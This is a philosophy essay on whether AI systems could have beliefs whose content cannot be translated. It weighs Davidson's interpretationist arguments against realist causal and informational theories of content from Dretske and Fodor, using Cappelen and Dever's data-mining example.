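# Realist theories of mental content and the possibility of untranslatable beliefs

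## The question of beliefs that no one could translate

An untranslatable belief would be one whose content no interpreter could put into words, however long the interpreter studied the believer. Philosophers of mind and language disagree about whether the idea is coherent. Some hold that to have a belief is just to be interpretable as having it. Donald Davidson, the best known of them, concluded that the idea of beliefs wholly beyond translation makes no sense. Others hold that a state gets its meaning from its causes, its history or its place in a mechanism, and on their view there is no obvious guarantee that people could say what every such state means. The debate first considered imagined foreigners and the vocabularies of superseded sciences, and artificial intelligence has since added a different sort of case.

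In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever imagine a community where average lifespans are falling and nobody can work out why. People feed everything they have into a data-mining system: medical records, weather patterns, economic indicators, crime reports, court rulings, social media activity and GPS traces of traffic. The system searches for significant patterns and eventually settles on one factor as crucial. It finds this factor in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system.

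The factor may already have a name, because it is a known disease or a parasite that thrives in certain weather, or it may be a disease that nobody has yet detected. But it might also cut across categories like "disease" and "violence", so that people would struggle even to work out what sort of thing it was. Could the system then be representing something that no one could ever say?

The story alone cannot settle the question. Cappelen and Dever stipulate that no human predicate, simple or compound, matches the system's category; they do not derive the mismatch from how data mining works. A sceptic can also reply that the machine has only found a correlation and represents nothing. Going further requires knowing what it takes for a state to represent something, and what would count as saying what it represents.

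### Content, vehicle, belief and translation

The content of a mental state is what it is about, or what it represents as being the case. In an example from Ryder's *Problems of representation II* (2009), John thinks that the sun is bright. The content of his judgement is that the sun is bright, which can be true or false.

The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content. In John's case, it is presumably some pattern of neural activity. Egan (2018), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, illustrates the difference between vehicle and content with an adding machine. One mapping runs from the machine's physical states to numerals, and a second runs from the numerals to numbers. The physical states that correspond to 2 and 3 cause the machine to enter the state that corresponds to 5. All the causation is among the physical states, and addends and sums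 appear only under the second mapping.

A system might use English words to carry something other than their usual content. Cappelen and Dever point out that if a credit-scoring system prints "Lucie is high risk", it takes a further and controversial argument to show that the output means that Lucie is high risk.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as roughly the attitude people have when they take something to be true. Content alone does not make a belief, since one person may believe that it will rain while another merely hopes so. On the most common account, a state with content counts as a belief only if it is available for drawing conclusions and for deciding how to get what one wants. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, grants that a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as being 60 degrees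 but doubts that it has beliefs in the ordinary sense. An alien belief would need alien content, meaning content that no expression of any present human language has, and it would also have to play the role of a belief in reasoning and action.

To translate an expression is to match it with one in another language that has the same content, as "Schnee ist weiss" matches "snow is white". Both languages must therefore be able to express that content. But someone with a good enough manual could translate Finnish into Hungarian without understanding either language. For this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Davidson preferred to talk of interpretation, where the interpreter comes to know what the speaker means.

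Metasemantics explains why a word or state has the content it has. Chalmers uses the plus sign to contrast it with semantics. The claim that "+" means addition is semantic, while the claim that it has this meaning because of how a community uses it is metasemantic. Similarly, the claim that a certain neuron represents edges is semantic, and the claim that it does so because of causal connections between the neuron and edges is metasemantic.

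An unusual metasemantics, or way in which words get their meanings, need not produce unusual content. Cappelen and Dever raise the possibility that the words of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, get their meanings partly from how Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied much of its training text, extracts and stores pages. No human word gets its meaning that way, but GPT-3's words could still mean exactly what they mean in English.

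### Interpretationism and realism about content

Interpretationism is the view that the best interpretation of a subject settles what the subject believes. Belief and interpretability therefore cannot come apart.

Realism about content is the view that facts about a system's states, causes, history or mechanism fix what those states represent, independently of any interpretation. On this view, a state would have its meaning even if nobody could work out what it was.

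In *Interpretivism*, Byrne states the interpretationist's claim more exactly. For any subject x and any proposition p, x believes that p if and only if a suitably informed Ideal Interpreter would be disposed to ascribe that belief to x. Interpretationists hold that this is knowable a priori, without investigating particular believers. The claim would be empty if the interpreter started with any knowledge of x's beliefs and desires, or if she were simply defined as infallible about them.

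Whether the formula rules out untranslatable beliefs depends on the ideal interpreter's abilities. Byrne introduces her as an idealised human being. If this means that she has unlimited concentration, perfect eyesight and freedom from error, she can ascribe only contents that a human mind could grasp, and untranslatable beliefs are ruled out. If she has the mind of a god, the formula rules out nothing, but she also adds nothing to the account. Byrne makes this point about W. V. O. Quine's radical translator, an imagined linguist who must decode an unknown language from behaviour alone. If God is the translator, the question is simply how the physical facts determine the facts about meaning. A realist can ask that question too. An interpretationist who wants to exclude untranslatable beliefs therefore has to explain why the limits of an improved human being should be the limits of belief.

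Some interpretationists do not rely on an ideal interpreter. In *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, Curry holds that to have a belief is to fit, well enough, some actual interpreter's working model of a person with that belief. The interpreter may misjudge whether someone fits the model, or no one may have made a judgement, so the view allows for beliefs that no one has noticed. It is harder to see how it allows for a belief that no one has a model of, unless another machine could be the interpreter.

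Realists deny that the limits of interpreters tell us much about the minds they interpret. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, argues that scientists' failure to specify exactly what certain neurons in a toad represent does not show that the neurons represent nothing. Orlandi is replying to Egan, whose position is easy to mistake for realism because Egan is a realist about vehicles, the internal structures that cause behaviour. But Egan treats the everyday content that theorists assign to these structures, such as "edge" or "fly", as a gloss that serves the theorists' explanatory purposes. On that view, if no theorist could write a gloss for a state, it is doubtful that the state means anything. Finding an unfamiliar structure inside a brain or a machine is therefore not enough to establish alien content, since one also needs a reason to think that the structure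 has a content of its own.

### Three strengths of alienness

"No one can say it" covers several conditions, and an argument that establishes a mild one may do nothing for a severe one.

The mildest case is content for which there is no word yet. The standard example is an undetected disease. It has no name, but doctors could describe it in vocabulary they already have ("a viral infection of the liver that ticks transmit") and then name it. Strictly speaking, this is hardly alien content, because the long description is already an expression of English, even though nobody has yet uttered it.

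Another possibility is content that people could learn but could not define in existing words. Cappelen and Dever suggest that people might learn the data-mining system's category by ostension (being shown examples), much as children learn "red". After seeing enough patients, birds and pressure systems that belong to the category, and enough things that do not, people might begin to sort new cases as the system does. They would then have a new word that they could not explain in the old ones. The history of science may contain real examples. Cappelen and Dever mention the concepts of mass before and after relativity, which perhaps cannot be fully expressed in each other's terms, though physicists did learn the new one. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, relied on this kind of case when he distinguished learning a language from translating it into one's own. He introduced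 the distinction in 1983, as Melogno (2020) recounts, partly to answer objections from Davidson.

The severe condition is content that is untranslatable in principle, which no interpreter could express even with new words, new theory and unlimited study. Pointing to instances (ostension) might not help, because people could memorise every instance the system had ever flagged and still have no idea what would make the next thing an instance. They would have the category's extension (the things it applies to) without its intension (what determines whether it applies, in any possible case). Cappelen and Dever allow that this could happen and suggest that people could then look for the most similar content of their own. That content might be very useful to the community with the falling lifespans, but it would not be a translation.

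Cappelen and Dever's boldest candidate for meeting the severe condition is a map-making system that keeps redesigning its own methods. It adopts a non-Euclidean geometry and combines spatial, temporal and political relations in one scheme, until people cannot understand its maps at all. But non-Euclidean geometry has been part of human mathematics since the nineteenth century, and the rest of the description is also in English. The example makes it easy to believe that a reader would be baffled, but it gives much less reason to think that a thousand years of study would not help. Chalmers is more guarded. He says that interpreters of AI should be open to propositions that neither their own language nor the system's can express, and that new notation might capture these as well as possible, though still imperfectly. He leaves open whether the imperfection would ever have to be permanent.

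Being untranslatable is different from being hard to discover. The digit in the 10^100th decimal place of pi may remain unknown forever, but the sentence "it is a 7" is meaningful and either true or false. Likewise, the cause of the falling lifespans could be something that nobody would have thought of in a century but that anyone can state in one sentence. It can also be hard to discover what a system believes. Chalmers notes that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running, so if some of a system's attitudes depended on such facts, an interpreter might never establish that it had them, though their contents could still be ordinary.

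The severe condition also differs from what the philosopher Matti Eklund means by an alien language, which is one whose sentences differ from familiar ones in the broad structure of their meaning. Mahant (2025), in *Alien Structure*, a review of Eklund's 2024 book of the same name, stresses that new concepts are not enough to make a language alien, and calls it an "easy question" whether languages with mutually untranslatable concepts exist, since some human languages may already have them. But the question is easy only for the milder conditions, since speakers of one human language can learn another. The data-mining category could be untranslatable in principle even though its structure is quite familiar, being true of some objects and not of others.

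### What the dispute turns on

The realist must first show that content fixed independently of interpreters can exceed what any human could express. Realism alone does not establish this. A state could have its content independently of interpreters and still be expressible by them, just as mountains exist independently of mapmakers and can still be mapped. If a state gets its content from a causal link to some property, people might be able to establish their own causal link to that property and attach a word to it. They might even stipulate that a new word means whatever the system's state means. How much could be untranslatable in principle depends heavily on whether a word acquired so easily would really express the content or only refer to it.

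Even if some content cannot be expressed, the state that carries it might not be a belief. Davidson's conclusion is about believers, so a detector with inexpressible content would not refute it. Cappelen and Dever concede that the AI systems they have in mind have nothing like desires, and have states "only analogically like beliefs". This concession weakens their example as a reply to Davidson, but it is also one of their two grounds for thinking that translation might fail, since a method that works by ascribing beliefs and desires cannot be applied to a system without them.

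Their other argument is that people could know a belief was there without being able to say what it was. Observers might see that an activity is intelligent, that beliefs and desires guide it and that it sorts objects into kinds, and still find that no human category groups those objects in the same way. An interpretationist will ask how the observers could tell that beliefs were guiding the activity if they had not already ascribed some particular ones. Watching the system flag patients and birds shows that it sorts things, but a coin-sorting machine also sorts things, so sorting alone does not show that a system has beliefs.

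## The case that belief requires interpretability

Davidson tied belief to interpretation because of what an interpreter has to do when she knows nothing about a speaker's language or opinions, a situation he called radical interpretation. Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, describes the question behind it as what knowledge would be enough to understand another person's speech, and what evidence could support that knowledge without assuming facts about meaning.

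In his 1973 essay *Radical Interpretation*, Davidson held that people face this task whenever they understand anyone, even a speaker of their own language. He later dropped that claim, as Ellis points out in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, and treated the task as a conceptual exercise. The exercise shows how beliefs, desires and meanings depend on one another, which is easy to overlook with a friend whose opinions one mostly knows.

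### Interpreting a speaker from scratch

People hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. Someone who knew either the meaning or the belief could infer the other, but the radical interpreter begins with neither. Her evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. Holding a sentence true is a mental attitude, but she can detect it without knowing what the sentence means or which belief it expresses, so Davidson thought she could start there without begging the question.

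The interpreter separates belief from meaning by holding belief fixed and solving for meaning, a strategy that Davidson borrowed from Frank Ramsey's work on decision theory. She fixes belief with the principle of charity, assuming that the speaker is largely rational and, in simple cases, believes what she would believe in the speaker's place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two assumptions in this principle: that the speaker's beliefs cohere with each other and with the speaker's behaviour, and that the speaker's most basic beliefs are about the things around the speaker that cause those beliefs. The interpreter may later give up any particular attribution, but she cannot give up charity as a whole, because without it she would have no reason to prefer one assignment of meanings to another.

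The interpreter builds a theory of truth for the speaker's language. It has a finite number of axioms about words and ways of combining them, and it yields for each sentence a theorem such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The logician Alfred Tarski had devised theories of this form to define truth, and he took for granted which sentences translate which. Davidson instead started from truth to arrive at meaning. He therefore needed some way to exclude "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green", which is also true, since snow is white and grass is green. His answer was that the same axioms must serve the whole language, and an axiom that connects "Schnee" with grass will give wrong results for other sentences about snow.

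Suppose an interpreter is sitting by a lake with a speaker of an unknown language. A heron lands, and the speaker says "kesh moru". He says "kesh lin" when a heron flies past and "bado moru" when a duck lands. When another duck lands, the interpreter says "kesh moru", and he seems to reject it. Assuming that he sees roughly what she sees, she guesses that "kesh" is true of herons, "bado" of ducks, "moru" of things that are landing and "lin" of things that are flying past. Her theory now predicts that "bado lin" is true if and only if a duck is flying past. She has never heard anyone say "bado lin", but she can test the prediction the next time a duck flies past.

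Suppose an interpreter has translated "kesh moru" as "a heron is landing", and at dusk the speaker says it while looking at a grey post in the reeds. "Kesh" may cover anything tall and grey, or the speaker may have mistaken the post for a heron. If he walks closer and takes the sentence back, she should attribute a false belief to him and keep her translation. If he says the same thing of the post in full daylight, she should probably revise the translation. Davidson thought that the concept of belief gets its point from cases like this, because belief accounts for the gap between what speakers hold true and what is true. Without charity, nothing would stop the interpreter from translating "kesh moru" as "a duck is landing" and adding that the speaker mistakes every heron for a duck.

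More than one theory of what a speaker means and believes will often fit everything the speaker says and does. Davidson compared such theories to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. On his view there is no further fact about which theory is correct, so a belief can be interpretable without having a unique translation.

### The argument against total failure of translation

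*On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson 1974) challenges the idea that different peoples or periods have conceptual schemes so different that beliefs in one have no counterparts in another. Davidson observed that its defenders tend to undermine it. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, held that Hopi and English cannot "be calibrated", yet he used English to convey what Hopi sentences mean. Davidson proposed to identify a scheme with a set of languages that can be translated into one another, so that two languages would belong to different schemes only if translation between them failed. The failure would be total if no significant range of sentences in one language could be translated into the other, and partial if some range could be and some could not.

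A quick argument against total failure of translation is that any evidence that people could not interpret some activity would also be evidence that the activity was not speech. Davidson accepted the conclusion but thought the argument amounted to little more than a decree that languages must be translatable. He wanted to know whether anything else could mark an activity as language, and he examined the answers he found in Whorf, Quine, Kuhn and the philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend. On their accounts, a language either organises the world (or experience) or fits it.

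Organising requires several things to organise. An instruction to organise a closet without arranging the shirts and shoes in it would be baffling. An alien language that organised the world would likewise have to pick out objects in it, and if people already talk about those objects, there would be a basis for translation. If the language organised experience instead, it would have to organise events such as stubbing a toe or hearing an oboe, and Davidson thought that such a language would have to be very like a human one.

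The remaining possibility is that a scheme fits the evidence. For a theory, fitting all possible evidence is the same as being true, so an alien scheme would be largely true but untranslatable. Davidson denied that anyone understands truth, as applied to a language, apart from translation. He relied on Tarski's test for a theory of truth, which requires that in "s is true if and only if p", the sentence that replaces "p" be s itself or a translation of s. If no translation is possible, nobody can say what it would be for the alien sentences to be true.

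The argument depends mostly on this last step, which seems too quick. An English speaker can state the truth conditions of a foreign sentence only by using an English one. This limits what she can state, but it does not show that the sentence has no truth conditions beyond those she can state. Thomas Nagel later accused Davidson of idealism for reasoning in this way. Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, records another objection, that organising and fitting may not be the only options. Many realists appeal to relations that are not on Davidson's list, such as a state's having the function of tracking some property.

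### The argument against partial failure

Davidson's case against partial failure begins with an everyday misunderstanding. Two friends watch a ketch sail by, and one says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands.) The speaker may have misjudged the boat, or he may use "yawl" for what his friend calls a ketch. If he has good eyes and a clear view, the second explanation is more plausible. His friend can work this out only because they agree about nearly everything else, including that there is a boat and that it has two masts.

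The same choice arises with an alien language. Suppose its speakers firmly reject a sentence that the interpreter's best theory translates as one everyone in her own community accepts. She might say that the speakers have a different concept, or adjust the translation elsewhere and say that they hold a different opinion. Davidson held that no general principle or appeal to evidence could force her to choose between these descriptions. Either way, she needs a background of shared belief to say where the difference lies, and the more the two sides share, the more precisely she can state it. She could therefore never be in a position to judge that the speakers' concepts or beliefs were radically different from her own.

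Goldberg thinks this argument makes the discussion of organising and fitting unnecessary. If interpreters could never identify a radical difference in part of a language, they could never identify a language that was different throughout. Davidson thought that if it makes no sense to say that schemes differ, it makes no sense to say that they are all the same either, so he did not infer that everyone shares a single scheme.

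### From evidence to belief

Most of the premises so far concern the interpreter's evidence. She has only held-true sentences to go on, has to assume agreement, and cannot cleanly separate a difference of concept from a difference of opinion. A realist can accept all of this. Ellis imagines a theorist for whom beliefs are like exhibits in a private museum inside the head (the image is Quine's). This theorist agrees that outsiders cannot see the exhibits and have to guess at them from speech, assuming that other people's collections resemble their own, but holds that the exhibits are there before anyone guesses.

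To reach a conclusion about belief itself, Davidson needs a premise that Ellis labels (N): for any being that thinks, some possible interpreter with access to all its potential behaviour could find out what it believes. Potential behaviour includes what the being would do in circumstances that never arise. Davidson clearly accepted (N), and Ellis quotes his remark that "what we could not interpret is not thought". But facts about how interpretation works cannot establish (N). People do interpret one another, which shows only that some minds are interpretable. As Ellis points out, some chairs are comfortable, and comfortable chairs feel good to sit in, but it does not follow that a chair has to feel good to sit in.

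Some philosophers reject (N) outright. Colin McGinn describes a person who systematically refuses to let experience shape his beliefs, and holds that such a person could exist, though no one could interpret him. John Searle holds that conscious mental states can exist and have all their essential properties however their owner behaves.

Beliefs explain behaviour. Someone takes an umbrella because she believes that it might rain, and a belief that would make no difference to what its owner did in any possible circumstances hardly seems to be a belief. This is probably the best independent support for (N), and it should matter to any realist who explains belief by its role in action. But it doesn't establish all that Davidson needs, because a belief could make a difference to behaviour even if no interpreter could tell from that difference what the belief was about.

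(N) is also weaker than it looks, because it does not require the interpreter to be human. Davidson considered a language called Plutonian that can be translated into Saturnian, which can be translated into English, even though Plutonian itself cannot. He replied that people would have to recognise that a Saturnian speaker was translating Plutonian, and that if the speaker told them so, they would start to wonder whether they had understood Saturnian correctly. That is a good reply to anyone who claims to have found such a chain of languages, but the chain might exist without people recognising it. Plutonian speakers would then satisfy (N) without being intelligible to people. To rule this out, Davidson would have to hold that any thinker could in principle interpret any other, a much stronger claim that Ellis distinguishes from (N).

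### Triangulation

Davidson later held that interpretation helps create content as well as reveal it. When the speaker by the lake says "kesh moru", the causes of his utterance include the heron, the light it reflects and the pattern of stimulation in his eyes. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) explains what Davidson called triangulation, his account of which cause an utterance is about. The interpreter is also responding to something in the environment, and the utterance gets its content from the cause that the two responses have in common, which here is the heron.

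Ludwig, in *Triangulation Triangulated*, distinguishes this from another use of the idea, in which triangulation serves as an analogy. There Davidson argued that a creature can have the concept of objective truth only if it communicates with another. His essay *Thought and talk* (1975) begins from the more obvious dependence of speech on thought. Someone who says "The candle is out" must intend to say something true only if the candle is out, and must believe that those words will do it. Davidson went on to argue that thought depends on speech as well. To believe something, he claimed, one must understand that one could be mistaken, and creatures get that understanding only by interpreting each other's speech. He accepted that a week-old infant does not think. (He also denied thoughts to Swampman, an accidental duplicate of himself with no causal history.)

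If these premises about the nature of belief are correct, nothing can have beliefs without ever having communicated with anyone. But Montminy, in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, argues that Davidson's reasons show at most that a thinker must be able to triangulate, not that it must already have done so. Montminy also denies that a second creature settles which cause a thought is about, because triangulation does not guarantee that thoughts are about distant objects rather than patterns of stimulation closer to the senses.

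Even if Davidson is right that content requires a second creature, that creature need not be human. Two copies of the data-mining system that flags patients, birds and a high-pressure system could respond to the same category, exchange signals and correct each other. If this counts as communication, the category is the common cause of their responses, and their signals have a content that people may be unable to express. A Davidsonian could object that people would have no grounds for calling the exchange communication until they could interpret it. But this is again a point about evidence, and triangulation was supposed to establish what content requires.

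### Dennett's and Lewis's versions

For Daniel Dennett, interpretation is a method of prediction. Someone who takes the intentional stance towards a thing treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett held that a believer is any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively. A dog or a chess computer can qualify, and Dennett was willing to treat a thermostat as a limiting case. Davidson, by contrast, reserved belief for creatures with language.

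Dennett's view does not imply Davidson's limit. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing them, whether or not anyone can find it. He added that creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that people miss. A machine's behaviour could therefore fall into a pattern that only another sort of predictor could describe in terms of beliefs. Dennett's account does limit how alien a believer can be, because the intentional stance works only on broadly rational systems, but such a system can still reason in a familiar way about subjects that are unfamiliar to us.

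In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis asked how all the physical facts about a man named Karl determine what Karl believes, wants and means. He said he was not asking how anyone could find out. On his account, Karl's beliefs and desires are the ones that best satisfy several constraints, including that they make his actions rational. Another constraint is a version of the principle of charity that allows for Karl's history, so that he should believe roughly what other people would believe if they had his evidence and training. A creature with very different senses and a very different past could therefore have very different beliefs and be just as reasonable.

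Nothing in Lewis's account seems to depend on all of Karl's attitudes being expressible, although he described one of his unknowns as Karl's attitudes expressed in "our language", which might suggest that they must be. In other work he treated contents as sets of possible situations (or as properties), and we can assign someone a belief with such a set as its content even if no sentence picks out that set.

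Requiring beliefs to be interpretable by an ideal interpreter who knew all the physical facts, like the godlike one Byrne considers, would therefore constrain belief much less than requiring a human to be able to translate them. Davidson gets his limit on belief by giving the interpreter human beliefs and concepts and then claiming that she could miss nothing.

### When interpretation finds no translation

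Cappelen and Dever suggest that a being's beliefs could guide it to sort things in a way that matches no human category. They present this possibility as a failure of Davidson's own method, because an interpreter could apply the method properly and still not get a translation.

Davidson had already allowed something like this, granting that one language may contain predicates whose extensions no predicate of another language matches. Interpreters can recognise the mismatch because both languages pick out the same objects and most of the rest translates. The data-mining system seems to fit this description. People know what patients, birds and weather systems are, and they supplied the records the system learned from. They can say that its category applies to one patient and not to another. Translation therefore fails only locally, and the failure is intelligible because so much around it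 is familiar, so the case does not undermine the argument against total failure.

Where there is no familiar background, as with the map-making system that redesigns its own methods, Davidson can question whether the observers have found beliefs at all. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it makes sense to ascribe a belief only against a background of many others, and here the observers could not specify even one.

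This defence is reasonable, but it concedes a lot. A machine with thousands of ordinary beliefs and one untranslatable belief would be consistent with everything Davidson says about local breakdowns. A machine with a hundred untranslatable beliefs presumably would be too, and he does not say at what point local failures add up to a radical difference. He could argue that people can learn an alien predicate and add it to their language once they see how it applies. That may be true of many predicates, but whether it is true of all of them depends on what human languages can come to express, and the principle of charity does not settle that.

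### Language models as separate worlds

In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Denson applies Davidson's arguments to large language models, which learn from text to produce text. Denson is replying to the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi, who argued in 2024 that such models produce meaningful language by combining many elements into a unified whole, much as Immanuel Kant thought the mind does. Fazi holds that because a language model has no senses, its words do not refer to anything outside it, and that it instead has a self-sufficient world of its own.

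Denson agrees that the models produce real language but regards the separate world as one more conceptual scheme. There is no neutral standpoint from which to compare it with the human world, and nobody could find the output wholly untranslatable and still regard it as language. People notice when a model invents a fact only because most of what it writes makes sense and concerns things they also know about. Fazi remarks that a model can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare" but will not relate either word to childhood summers by the Mediterranean. Denson answers that a model trained on enough writing from that coast might associate the words with such memories about as well as most English or Italian speakers do.

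The argument is more convincing about what the models write than about what goes on inside them. A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Denson says that translation between these vectors and English neither succeeds nor fails, because the vectors are no more a use of language than a brain's electrochemical activity is. A realist can agree that the vectors are not sentences and still ask what they represent. A model might write ordinary English while one of its internal states has a content that no English sentence expresses.

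Denson also grants that people interpret a model's output without supposing that the model believes it or holds it true. This departs significantly from Davidson, for whom interpretation starts from the sentences that a speaker holds true. If a model holds nothing true, the meaning of its output must have another source. Denson suggests that it comes partly from the beliefs of the people who wrote the training text, although the processing changes that text too much for particular beliefs to carry over. On this account, people can understand the models because the models learned from human writing, and a system that learned only from sensor readings would lack this source of meaning.

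## Causal and informational theories of content

Causal theories of content are realist views that do not require a system to borrow its meanings from human writers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that they start from the idea that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. These theories model thoughts on natural signs. Smoke means fire, and twelve rings in a tree stump mean twelve years of growth, even if nobody ever looks. But natural signs cannot be false. If there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire, whereas a person can think there is a fire when there is none. A causal theory has to explain, without relying on anyone's interpretation or intentions, how a state can be wrong about the world.

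### Dretske on information

Fred Dretske began *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) with the mathematical theory of communication, which engineers use to measure how much information a channel transmits. The throw of a die, for instance, generates about 2.6 bits, because it reduces six equally likely possibilities to one. Dretske wanted to know which information a particular signal carries, and in his *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) he restated his answer. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

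P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if its reading, together with what the receiver already knows about the possibilities (k), makes this certain, and k alone does not. If a chess player learns that her opponent's knight is not on a particular square, and she already knows that it must be on either that square or one other, the signal also carries the information that the knight is on the other square.

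Dretske's definition mentions a receiver, but it doesn't require an interpreter to assign a content to the signal. The receiver is only the system that the signal reaches, and if it knows nothing, k drops out. Dretske thought that information exists whether or not anyone can extract it, and that it was in the world before there were any minds.

The probability must come from a law, so a coincidental correlation isn't enough, however long it lasts. Two rooms may both be at 72°F, but a thermometer in one carries no information about the other room, because it would have read 72°F whatever the temperature next door.

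Dretske required a probability of exactly 1 because a lower threshold would cause three problems. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that something is F and the information that it is G without carrying the information that it is both. Information could also violate what Dretske called the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. With a probability of 0.91 at each link, the probability across the whole chain could fall below 0.9. Finally, a lower threshold would break the connection between information and knowledge. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

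Suppes, in *Probability and information*, called the requirement a mistake, though not a fatal one for Dretske's general plan. Any gauge can stick, so the requirement seems to imply that no signal ever carries information. Dretske replied that probabilities make sense only relative to conditions that one treats as fixed, such as the stiffness of the gauge's spring. He called these channel conditions and admitted that there is something "arbitrary or pragmatic" in choosing them. An interpretationist could argue that if somebody's purposes determine which breakdowns to ignore, they also help determine what the gauge indicates. To avoid this conclusion, a realist needs facts about the system itself to determine which conditions are fixed.

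Information in Dretske's sense is never false, so he appealed to learning to explain how beliefs can be. An adult shows a child birds and other things, and corrects her, until some structure in her brain responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", her belief is false, because the structure still means *bird*, the information it developed to carry.

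### Fodor on asymmetric dependence

Jerry Fodor also held that causal laws fix content, but he did not think that a period of learning could separate the causes that matter from the ones that do not. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) and the title essay of *A Theory of Content* (1990) he relied on the way some causal laws depend on others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, a mental symbol "X" means X if three conditions hold:

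1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If anything that is not an X causes "X"s, it does so only because Xs do, and Xs do not cause "X"s because it does.
3. The dependence in the second condition holds at a single time, and is not a matter of which link came first.

Suppose that at dusk foxes often trigger someone's mental symbol for dogs, but only because dogs trigger it and foxes look like dogs. If dogs stopped triggering the symbol, foxes would stop too. But if she learned to tell the animals apart, only foxes would stop triggering it. Her symbol therefore means *dog*, and she makes an error when a fox triggers it. The third condition keeps the theory from implying that salivation means food in cases like Pavlov's, where a bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier.

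These conditions refer to properties, symbols and laws, but not to an interpreter. Fodor used this against Davidson in his 2002 review of *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* for the London Review of Books. Davidson held that it takes a second creature to determine which link in a causal chain a thought is about. Fodor suggested that a thought is about mice if mice cause it and would still cause it in similar circumstances. If that works, the thinker does not need an interpreter. Nor would an interpreter help if it failed, because two creatures can respond to the same mouse while one thinks *pest* and the other thinks *furry thing*.

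### From lawful dependence to alien content

A realist can now argue for alien content in three steps:

1. An internal state of a system can depend lawfully on a property, K, for which no human being has a concept.
2. The lawful dependence of a state on a property fixes the state's content.
3. Therefore an internal state can have a content that no human being can now express.

The first premise is easy to accept in some form. A photographic plate left beside uranium salts in 1860 would have darkened, although nobody yet had the concept of radioactivity. But K must be something that can figure in a law. If the patients, birds and pressure system in Cappelen and Dever's story have nothing in common except that the data-mining system groups them together, there is no property for its state to depend on. The second premise is shorthand for a longer condition. Dretske would require that the state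 came to depend on K through learning, and Fodor would require that its other causes depend on K.

How alien the content is depends on what "no concept" means in the first premise. If people lack a single word for K but could describe it, the argument shows only the mildest form of untranslatability. If no human concept, simple or compound, matches K, the content is properly alien, though people might still learn to recognise K from examples.

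To show that some content is untranslatable in principle, the realist needs the further premise that no human could ever acquire a thought or word that depends on K in the right way. Neither theory supports this premise, and each gives some reason to doubt it. By the xerox principle, if the machine's state carries the information that K is present, and a person's thought carries the information that the machine is in that state, then the thought also carries the information that K is present. The person could use the machine to detect K, much as a Geiger counter is used to detect radioactivity.

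That would not yet show that the person's thought means *K*, since it might be about the machine. People can think about radioactivity and not just about clicks, but a causal theorist has to explain how. Fodor's theory makes translation easier in another respect. According to *Atomism pluralism and conceptual content* (2020), theories of this type distinguish concepts only by what they refer to and by their formal properties as symbols. If the content of the machine's state is just the property K, any human word that refers to K would have the same content, however differently people and the machine detect it.

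### K, or K and the exceptions

Both theories have trouble explaining error. Suppose one of a machine's internal states has been active 1,000 times. K was present 950 of those times. Another 30 times, K was absent but something else, M, produced similar sensor readings, and the remaining 20 times a faulty sensor triggered the state. On a realist view, these facts would hold even if nobody had the concept of K needed to record them.

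It seems natural to say that the state means *K* and was wrong 50 times. But why not say that it means *K or M or a faulty sensor*, and was never wrong? This is the disjunction problem, which Fodor made famous in 1984. Dretske's definition, taken on its own, favours the wrong answer. If the counts reflect the underlying probabilities, then

P(K | state active) = 950/1,000 = 0.95

P(K or M or a faulty sensor | state active) = 1,000/1,000 = 1.

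Only the long disjunction meets Dretske's standard. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 would let K qualify, but the disjunction would still qualify. A lower threshold would also revive the problem about combining information. If some property L was present on 950 occasions and absent on a different 50, the state would carry the information that K is present and the information that L is present, but not the information that both are, because they occurred together only 900 times.

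Dretske can set aside the 20 sensor faults, since a working sensor is a plausible channel condition. The 30 cases of M are harder to dismiss because M is part of the machine's surroundings, and treating its absence as a fixed condition already assumes that the state does not mean *K or M*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar difficulty for any appeal to normal conditions. Even if only dogs cause a symbol when the light is good, we still need a reason to say that it means *dog* and not *dog in good light*.

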